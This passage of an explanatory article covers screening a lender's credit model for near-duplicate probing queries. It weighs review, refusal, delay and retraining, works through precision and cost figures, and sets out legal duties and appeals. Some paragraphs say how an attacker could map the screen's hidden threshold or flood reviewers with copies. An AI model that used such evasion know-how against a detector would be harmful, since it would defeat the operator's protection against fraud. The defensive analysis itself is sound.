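Neither approach would find forty strangers who use their own phones and bank accounts. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) defines an attribute's fan-out as the number of people or accounts linked to it, so a device that has served forty accounts has a fan-out of 40. The operator could adapt this idea by treating a group of near-identical profiles as a shared attribute and counting the accounts linked to it. This would be Hall's count restricted to one entry per account.

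That is difficult to test on public data. The synthetic bank applications that Jesus and colleagues published include precomputed counts. A copy on Hugging Face has columns named `date_of_birth_distinct_emails_4w` and `device_distinct_emails_8w`, apparently the number of email addresses seen with one birth date in four weeks and with one device in eight. Researchers can test whether such counts help predict fraud, but they can't reliably recount near-duplicates from the rows. The generator produced each application separately, and *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* points out that such generators cannot reproduce patterns that link one row to another. If the bank's real data contained forty copies of a profile, the published version would not necessarily contain forty similar rows.

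## Corrective action and the cost of false positives

An alarm does not stop anyone unless the operator acts on it. Hall does not specify the corrective action, but elsewhere in his O'Reilly article he mentions recording an incident, sending a record for manual processing, requiring a second form of authentication and adding an artificial delay. An operator can also withhold the prediction, refuse the request or close the account.

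| Action | Cost to an attacker | Cost to an honest user | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the alarm | None until someone reads the record | Some loss of privacy | Yes, by deleting the record |
| Send it to a person | A wait and a risk of exposure | A wait | Yes |
| Ask for more authentication | Another phone, card or document for each identity | A few minutes, or longer for people without the right documents | Yes, except for users who give up |
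| Slow down | A longer search | A longer wait | Yes, except for the time lost |
| Withhold the prediction | The answer to that query | No quote or decision | Yes, by releasing it later |
| Refuse | The loan | The loan, and perhaps a purchase that depended on it | Only partly |
| Close the account | The price of a new account | All use of the service, including unfinished business | Only partly |

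Recording works only if someone reads the records, which the bank that Berg and colleagues studied rarely did.

Delaying responses works best against a search in which each query depends on the previous answer. An attacker could avoid the wait by sending many guesses at once, but this takes far more queries. Forty simultaneous queries at evenly spaced incomes narrow a 40,000-euro range to about 976 euros, while six sequential queries narrow it to 625.

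If the system withholds an answer, an attacker can guess that the screen has flagged something. A refusal that looks like the model's own answer misleads the attacker into thinking that the income cut-off is higher than it is, but it would also give an honest applicant false information about their own creditworthiness.

### Precision depends on how often attacks happen

Suppose someone sends 50 near-copies in one day to the lender with 20,000 daily applications. With a count threshold of three, the first three copies pass and the other 47 raise alarms. As calculated in the section on thresholds, the same screen also produces about 23 false alarms a day. If there is a campaign like this every day, precision per alarm is

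47 / (47 + 23) ≈ 67%

If there is one a month, the same 47 true alarms compete with 30 days of false ones:

47 / (47 + 30 · 23) = 47 / 737 ≈ 6%

The screen is equally good in both cases, and only the frequency of attacks differs.

The operator can get much better precision by looking at the count itself. About 95 percent of the chance matches have exactly three near-duplicates, whereas the counts in the campaign rise from three to 49. With one campaign a month, the figures are:

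| Near-duplicates required | False alarms a month | True alarms a month | Precision per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 690 | 47 | 6% |
| 4 | 34 | 46 | 57% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 45 | 97% |

This suggests mild action at three near-duplicates and harsher action at higher counts. Pal and colleagues similarly propose that VarDetect use several thresholds to trigger alarms of increasing severity, and that a security team inspect the user's activity before acting.

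Real applications cluster, so the harsher steps have to start at a higher count than the table implies. In the earlier example where 5 percent of applications come from crowded groups, the lender gets 353 false alarms a day. Precision is then 0.4 percent at three near-duplicates, 2.4 percent at five and 95 percent at ten. The ten-query search for an income cut-off never reaches a count of ten, so the lender could use only its milder steps against it.

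### When an action is worth the harm it does

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm points to an attack, *L* the loss that acting on it would prevent, and *H* the harm that acting would do to an innocent applicant. The operator should act if

*p* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *H*

which is the same as *p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*). Suppose that refusing a fraudulent application saves the lender 1,000 euros and that refusing an honest one does 200 euros of harm. Refusal is then justified if *p* is above 200/1,200, or about 17 percent. It passes this test if campaigns are daily and fails it if they are monthly.

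Review has a different balance. It costs money whether or not the applicant is honest, it misses some attacks, and it harms only the few innocent people whom the reviewer wrongly refuses. If *R* is the cost of one review, *s* the share of attacks the reviewer stops and *w* the share of honest applicants the reviewer wrongly refuses, then review is worthwhile if

*p* · *s* · *L* > *R* + (1 − *p*) · *w* · *H*

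*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, offers some possible values. Its analysts take a median of six minutes per case, wrongly refuse 3 percent of legitimate payments, and stop between 50 and 85 percent of fraudulent ones, depending on the type of fraud. All these figures are assumptions, and its designers state that every result about analyst capacity depends on them. The review times are skewed, so the average is about 7.2 minutes, which would cost 6 euros at 50 euros an hour. With *s* at 55 percent, the expected gain per alarm is:

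| Action | Monthly campaigns, *p* = 6% | Daily campaigns, *p* = 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 64 − 187 = −123 euros | 671 − 66 = +606 euros |
| Review | 35 − 12 = +23 euros | 369 − 8 = +361 euros |

With monthly campaigns, the lender should review flagged applications but not refuse them automatically. With daily campaigns, refusal is better than review, and both are better than doing nothing. On these figures, review is best when *p* is between about 2 and 29 percent.

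*L* is easy to overestimate when the attacker is probing. If forty people copy a favoured profile, each approval may cause a separate loss, but fifty queries sent to find an income cut-off lead to only one bad loan. If that loan would cost the lender 5,000 euros, stopping the whole campaign saves that amount, or about 106 euros per true alarm.

Reviewing everything can then cost more than it saves. Each false alarm costs 6 euros in staff time and another 6 euros for the 3 percent risk of a wrong refusal. The month's 690 false alarms cost 8,280 euros, more than the loan. If the lender reviews only applications with at least four near-duplicates, the false alarms cost about 410 euros, and a reviewer still sees the campaign at its fifth copy.

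*H* should include the applicant's losses as well as the lender's. A lender that counts only its own lost profit might put the harm of refusing an honest borrower at 50 euros, even if the borrower loses a deposit on a flat. At that value, automatic refusal would appear justified whenever *p* is above 4.8 percent, as it is with monthly campaigns.

### Reviewing every application with a near-duplicate

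Hall's example rule, which sends a query to human review whenever `num_similar_queries` is above zero, is mild and reversible. It triggers on the second copy, so it is one of the few rules that could interrupt a very short search. It also suits services with little traffic. If two unrelated applications matched with the same probability as before, 1 in 100,000, a lender with 200 applications a day would have about 12 false alarms a month. One campaign of 50 copies a month would add 49 true alarms, so precision would be about 80 percent.

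At 20,000 applications a day, the rule would flag about 3,600 honest ones. Reviewing them at 7.2 minutes each would take around 430 hours a day, which would require more than fifty full-time reviewers. With one campaign a month, precision would be under 0.05 percent, far below the 2 percent at which review pays for itself.

The larger lender could reduce false alarms to about four a day by cutting the distance threshold to a quarter, but the rule would then miss an attacker who takes larger steps.

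### Retraining the model to mark down repeats

Hall also suggests that a later version of the model could learn to give negative outcomes to records with high `num_similar_queries` values. This needs no reviewers and takes effect at scoring time. The model can weigh the count against other fields, so three near-duplicates count less against an applicant with a long repayment history. It would also disrupt a search, because the answer to each new query would depend partly on how many similar queries came before it.

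The main objection is that the count describes other people's behaviour. If forty workers from a new factory apply for similar loans on one day, the first has a count of zero and the fortieth may have a count of 39. The model could approve the first and refuse the last, although they have the same job, income and debts. An applicant can't correct this by repaying debts or finding a better job. Someone could also deliberately harm an applicant by sending near-copies of that person's application first.

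The lender's choice of training labels determines whether the penalty reflects a real risk. If the lender labels every flagged record as a bad outcome, 690 of the 737 bad labels (94 percent) belong to honest applicants when campaigns are monthly, and the new model would learn to repeat the screen's mistakes. If the lender uses confirmed fraud and actual defaults instead, honest borrowers who repaid would reduce the penalty, and the model would learn a large penalty only if high counts were associated with losses.

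Even good labels become less reliable once the model is in use. A refused applicant never has the chance to repay, so the lender never finds out if the refusal was wrong. If the lender treats refusals as bad outcomes in the next round of training, the model becomes more likely to repeat the wrong ones. Contaminated reference data has the opposite effect, because undetected attacks in the data make a detector more likely to accept later attacks.

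It is safer to keep the count out of the credit model and use it to decide how much to verify. The fortieth factory worker might then have to send a payslip, but would get the same decision as the first once the lender confirmed the job.

### How false alarms affect reviewers

Layman and Roden (2023) tested the effect of false alarms in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited participants, mostly from computing mailing lists and security courses at one university, to play junior analysts. Each participant judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", such as logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Of the 50 alarms, 25 were false for one group and 43 for the other. Participants were not told how reliable the alarms were and received no feedback on their decisions.

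| Median result | 50% of alarms false (25 people) | 86% of alarms false (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms passed on for investigation | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in true alarms caught was not. Precision fell by 47 percentage points, a relative fall of about 59 percent, although the abstract describes it as a fall of 47 percent.

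Precision drops when true alarms become rarer, even if people judge each alarm equally well, and this would account for most of the second group's lower precision. The medians imply that the first group escalated about 21 percent of false alarms. Someone who did the same with 43 false alarms, and caught 83 percent of the seven true ones, would have a precision of about 39 percent. The groups' average overall accuracy was also almost the same, at 75 and 76 percent. The extra time is clearer evidence of a burden on the reviewers.

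The result may not hold for a lender with monthly campaigns, where 94 percent of alarms are false. Layman and Roden note that people in an earlier experiment on phishing emails did miss more attacks when attacks were very rare, and they suggest that sensitivity may suffer only in such extreme conditions. Their own sessions also lasted about an hour, which is too short to show how months of false alarms affect a reviewer's attention.

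Similarity screens also pose a particular difficulty for reviewers, because they show pairs that a computer has already found hard to tell apart. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested this with faces that four recognition algorithms had matched, using about 200 reviewers for each algorithm. Reviewers were worse at spotting the algorithms' errors at settings that allowed more false matches. How often they accepted a false match also varied by algorithm. A loan reviewer who sees only two similar forms faces much the same difficulty, and so needs information that the screen did not use, such as a payslip or a call to the employer.

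An attacker can also try to overwhelm the reviewers. A thousand near-copies in a day would produce 997 alarms and about 120 hours of work, and could hide a separate, smaller attack. The lender can limit this by grouping similar alarms into one case. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* similarly flags whole windows of traffic instead of individual queries, and describes this as closer to how operators handle alerts. The lender must also decide in advance whether an application that nobody reviews in time should go through or wait.

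### Exemptions that nobody removes

After enough false alarms, staff may exempt the source, such as every applicant from the new factory. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied such exemptions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of attack. Over nine years, the maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years.

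Each exclusion may have been sensible when someone added it. One security centre that Dhananjeyan and U cite received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01 percent were real attacks. Another 49 percent correctly matched a rule but had an ordinary business explanation. Alerts on the forty factory workers' applications would be of this second kind, since the applications really are near-duplicates.

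Many of the exclusions were also easy to exploit. Of those based on a file's location or name, 64.1 percent could apply to a program without special privileges if it chose the right filename. An employer's name on a loan form is just as easy to copy. The lender can reduce the risk by verifying the job before granting an exemption and by giving each exemption an expiry date. The study examined the text of shared rules, so it does not show how many attackers used these gaps.

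### Legal duties when a lender refuses

In the United States, Regulation B sets out what a lender must tell applicants it refuses. The rule and its official commentary appear in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender must generally notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must either state specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing internal standards or policies, or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, isn't specific enough.

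These duties affect a duplicate screen in several ways:

- If the model scores `num_similar_queries` and the count is a principal reason for refusal, the lender must disclose that factor, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.
- If a high count leads to automatic denial, the lender must disclose the specific factor that caused it.
- If an application passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed.

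An attacker who receives a truthful notice will therefore learn that the screen exists. However, the commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender might only need to give a reason such as "number of similar applications received", without disclosing the distance threshold or time window. Falsely citing the applicant's income to mislead an attacker would conflict with the lender's duty to give the actual reasons.

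Asking for more evidence fits these rules better. If an application lacks information that the applicant can supply, the lender can send a written notice that names the missing information and sets a reasonable deadline. If the applicant never replies, the lender has no further duty to respond, provided the notice said so. The lender can't avoid the rules by calling every early request a quote, because under the CFPB commentary a prequalification request becomes an application if the lender evaluates the person's information, decides not to approve the request and tells them so.

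The CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on algorithms, but its *Comment for 1002.9* still requires lenders to give accurate, specific reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars, withdrawn on 12 May 2025, on refusals by complex credit models. In one of them, the CFPB had said that lenders could not rely on its sample list of reasons if those reasons were inaccurate.

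A screen can also harm some groups more than others, for example if members of one ethnic group often share employers and neighbourhoods. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, explains that since 21 July 2026 Regulation B no longer includes the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be discriminatory because of its results. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders to keep checking for such effects, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

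Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An operator that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

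A reviewer who approves every flag without checking it may not satisfy Article 22. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a court might treat the screen's flag as an automated decision if reviewers almost always follow it. The reviewer therefore needs the authority, time and evidence to overrule the screen.

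### Trial operation without action

A lender can first run the screen for some weeks, recording alarms without acting on them. Staff inspect a sample of the alarms, and the lender later learns which flagged borrowers repaid. This avoids harming honest applicants while the thresholds may still be wrong, but any attackers also get through.

A short trial measures the rate of false alarms much more precisely than the rate of attacks. If the lender sees one campaign in a month, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is from about one every three years to between five and six a month. Precision could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 28 percent. On the earlier figures, even review would be too expensive at the low end of that range, while automatic refusal would be better than doing nothing at the high end. The trial alone can't justify automatic refusal, so the lender should start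 with review and keep counting campaigns.

When the lender refuses applicants, it can't learn how they would have repaid. It can keep some of this information by processing a small random share of flagged applications as normal, perhaps only for small loans. The lender loses some money when one of these applicants is a fraudster, but it needs the outcomes to notice when its refusals are wrong.

### Delayed account closure

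Chen and colleagues suggest that the operator could close a flagged account after a random number of further queries instead of immediately. If the operator always closes the account immediately, the attacker knows which query triggered the alarm. A random delay makes it harder for the attacker to stop just short of the next alarm.

The delay also gives the attacker more answers from each account. With immediate closure, the average Boundary Attack needed 288 accounts of 51 queries each. If the operator waits for between zero and 100 further queries, each account provides 101 queries on average, and the attacker needs about 146 accounts. The ten-query search for an income cut-off would probably finish before the account closed.

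The random delay also doesn't completely hide the distance threshold, though it makes the threshold slower to find. An attacker can keep the spacing between queries constant within each account and see whether the account stays active. Each test of whether a spacing is too close can halve the range of possible thresholds, so ten accounts could narrow it by a factor of about 1,000.

The delay helps honest users if someone reviews the case before the account closes. A broker whose clients all work at one hospital could then keep trading while a reviewer calls the hospital. If the operator instead closes the account automatically when the delay ends, the broker suffers the same harm a little later.

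### Appeals

Even with review, some honest people will lose a loan or an account, so they need a way to challenge the decision. A good appeal relies on evidence that is easy for an honest person to provide and hard for an impostor to fake. For example, a factory worker can ask the employer to confirm the job, while someone who copied the worker's profile probably can't. Someone who didn't make the original decision should decide the appeal using this new evidence, because a second look at the same two similar forms may repeat the first mistake.

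The number of appeals is a poor measure of false alarms. If the lender wrongly refused 23 people a day and one in five appealed, it would receive fewer than five appeals a day. The other 18 or so might go to another lender or assume that the refusal was correct. The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor estimate of the share of refusals that were wrong, because people with good evidence are more likely to appeal. The lender should also contact a random sample of refused applicants.

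Attackers can appeal too, and a detailed reply could help them adjust their next attempt. The lender can reduce this risk by explaining which claim it could not verify and withholding the exact thresholds. It should also record successful appeals as false alarms before it retrains the model or recalibrates the screen.

Reopening the broker's account after a successful appeal is not enough, because the old queries left in the history could cause the next application for a nurse at the same hospital to trigger another alarm immediately. The operator can mark the cleared applications as legitimate and stop counting them within that broker's account, while keeping them in the pooled history in case somebody else copies them.
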